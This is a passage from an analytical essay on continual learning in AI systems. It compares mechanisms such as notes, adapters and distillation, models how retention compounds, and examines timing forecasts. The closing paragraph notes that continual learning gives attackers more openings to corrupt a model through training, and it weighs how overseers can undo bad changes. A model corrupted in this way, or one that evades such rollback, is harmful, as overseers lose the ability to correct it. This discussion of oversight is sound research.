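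Patel suggested to Amodei that coding agents have advanced quickly because the code serves as an external memory, which many other jobs may lack. Amodei answered that reading the code into the context replaces the learning a new employee would do on the job, where understanding the code might take six months.

The strongest objection to the argument is that notes can keep information, but only the model can turn it into better work. If a frozen model lacks a skill, a longer file of advice may never supply it, as in Patel's example of the saxophone. Mowshowitz answers in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that a software system, unlike the saxophone student, can consult millions of words of instructions, write new tools, and send the same "student" back to the same attempt as often as necessary. *Are we in a continual learning overhang* makes a similar point by analogy, noting that engineers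 built aeroplanes without working out how to flap wings.

Premise 1 therefore holds only in a weaker form: gains have to outlast the context, but they don't always have to enter the model. If "absorbed" keeps the narrow meaning used so far, the conclusion is too strong, because a company whose assistant improves through notes has something worth forecasting. Widening the word to cover the whole system, including notes, makes the conclusion correct but less informative, since almost every AI product now keeps some lasting record.

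### Premise 2: whether any lasting mechanism will do

A lasting change does not help if it is the wrong kind of change. Weights that change during reading tend to lose exact details, and direct weight edits have removed faults without clearly adding knowledge. Harrington and colleagues compared eight methods and found that none did best on every kind of change. Transformer compares an adapter to sticky notes in a cookbook, which work well for adjusting recipes but could hardly turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

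One reply is that a product can combine mechanisms. It could save the name of a database in a note immediately, train an adapter on a company's coding style once there are enough examples, and leave general skills to the next full model. Hou and colleagues expect learned abilities to move between such places over time, so the mechanisms need to cover every kind of change only as a group. This is a good answer, but something then has to decide which lesson goes where, and premise 2 leaves out that task. A wrong choice could put a temporary rule into the weights or leave a basic skill in a file that nobody retrieves.

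Another reply is that the differences are matters of degree and may shrink. Ryan Greenblatt, whose response to Patel appears in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. On this view, AI systems are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but are improving at both. Software might also find the mechanism itself. *Metalearning continual learning algorithms* uses gradient descent to search for a network that updates itself to balance new learning against forgetting, without a hand-designed penalty. This is close to what Sutton means by a meta-method. However, the experiments covered only image classification on small standard datasets, so they are weak evidence about learning a job.

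### Premise 3: whether the routes fail separately

Having several routes is reassuring only if they can fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are five routes and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. If there is also a 30% chance of an obstacle that stops every route, the chance of total failure rises to about 32%, and adding more routes cannot bring it below 30%.

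Context distillation, self-generated data, trained adapters and automated post-training all end in gradient updates, so a problem with repeated gradient updates affects all of them. They also fail in similar ways. When repeated distillation, self-play or training on predecessors' text collapsed, each round had started with the damage left by the previous one. Hou and colleagues describe a similar problem in ordinary post-training, where each stage can erode what earlier stages established.

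Defenders of premise 3 can point out that none of these collapses was inevitable. Hou and colleagues cite work in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights took in large new bodies of text with almost no loss, simply by raising the learning rate again at the start of each stage and mixing in a small share of the old text. They also cite evidence that some forgetting is only apparent, because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task. Freezing the network's lowest layers largely prevents this.

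The evidence on scale is less clear. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that large pre-trained models have less interference between old and new learning, and that common techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, help preserve plasticity. But one study in Hou and colleagues' survey found that forgetting got worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights.

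A developer can also avoid the problem by retraining from the original weights each time. Premise 3 is therefore correct that developers can recover from a failed update, provided that someone has kept the data and can pay for the retraining. Its assumption that the routes succeed or fail independently is wrong.

### A small model of retention

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on keeping earlier gains. Suppose each round of learning adds a gain g, and a fraction r of all earlier gains survives the round. Then:

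new total = r × old total + g

total after n rounds = g × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, the total approaches g / (1 − r), where each round destroys as much as it adds. If r is exactly 1, the total is n × g, which grows without limit.

| Share of earlier gains kept (r) | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0g | 2.0g | 2g |
| 0.9 | 6.5g | 10.0g | 10g |
| 0.99 | 9.6g | 63.4g | 100g |
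| 1 | 10g | 100g | None |

After ten rounds, a system that keeps 99% of its knowledge each round is less than 50% ahead of one that keeps 90%. After 100 rounds, it has more than six times as much. A short experiment can therefore make two methods look similar even if their long-run results would be very different. Learning twice as much per round only doubles the most a system can accumulate, whereas cutting the loss per round from 10% to 1% multiplies it by ten. Retention matters most in the long run, as the argument's defenders would expect.

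But r depends on the mechanism. The CORTEX experiment described earlier, which tested old facts again after 25 further updates, gives a rough idea of how much r can vary. If the model began with all of those facts right and lost the same share at each update, r was at least 0.998 with replay (which would give a limit of more than 600g), 0.964 with new units and no replay (about 28g), and 0.904 with adapters and no replay (about 10g). These are extrapolations from one experiment, but the three versions differed only in where they stored the changes and whether they replayed old questions. Someone who knew only that a system "absorbs experience" could not tell which limit applied.

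The arithmetic leaves out at least two things. A model should forget some lessons, such as old table names after a company reorganises its database, so r should count only gains that are still useful. Learning may also make later learning easier. Suppose each round adds a further gain of c times the existing total. The total is then multiplied by r + c each round before g is added. With r = 0.9 and c = 0.05, the limit doubles to 20g. With c = 0.1, there is no limit, and above that, growth accelerates. A mechanism that forgets can therefore keep improving if what it retains adds enough to the next round's gains. There is little evidence for this, and in the self-editing experiment with the small Qwen model, getting better at mathematics did not make the model a better editor.

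### Where the argument holds and where it fails

The argument is mostly sound for long-run capability. To predict whether AI systems will eventually build on years of their own experience, we don't need to know whether adapters, distillation or a new architecture will work best. At least one method, or a combination, just has to achieve high retention at an affordable cost. Developers can switch when a better method appears, and they have strong commercial reasons to look for one.

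The mechanism does affect timing. Suppose one method gains 3 points per round and keeps 80% of earlier gains, while another gains 1 point and keeps 98%. The first levels off at 15 points and the second at 50, but the second doesn't overtake the first until round 18. Eighteen rounds take less than four days if each lasts five hours, but nine years if each is a new model released every six months. Anyone forecasting a date therefore needs to state which mechanism they assume and how long a round takes.

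Real forecasts show the same dependence. In June 2025, Patel expected human-like learning on the job by about 2032, while the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo expected it by the end of 2028. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* quotes Kokotajlo's explanation that AI would speed up the search for better learning methods once it could outperform the best human programmers. In his scenario *AI 2027*, developers start with a crude solution, adding another fine-tuning run every week and later every day, before a more elegant one replaces it. Both agreed that lasting learning mattered, so the principle could not settle their disagreement about timing.

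Plans can also depend on which route progress takes. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, observed that AI companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build environments where models practice skills such as using a web browser or Excel. Patel argued that training in those skills before release would make little sense if a model that learns like a person were close. If progress comes mainly from better training before release, the same environments are a sound investment.

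The computation needed to absorb experience depends almost entirely on the mechanism. With full attention, a model takes a million times as long to process the ten-millionth token of a context as the tenth, according to NVIDIA, whereas a model that compresses the text into its weights takes the same time for each. But updating weights does not always save computation. *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that some methods for preventing forgetting need more weight updates than training again from scratch. A company that accepts that its assistant should absorb experience could therefore still lose money by choosing the wrong mechanism.

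The argument is weakest on oversight. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), the abstract of a conference talk, notes that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that doesn't change. Any lasting route breaks that assumption, so the principle does matter in that respect. All the researchers who answered the question in the *Perspectives on continual learning* survey expected continual learning to give attackers more opportunities to corrupt a model through training. But what an overseer can do about a bad change depends on the route. A person can read and delete a note, detach an adapter, or restore an old checkpoint, though restoring a checkpoint also removes later lessons. A regulator therefore needs to know how a product learns, as well as that it does, before deciding which of these to ask for.
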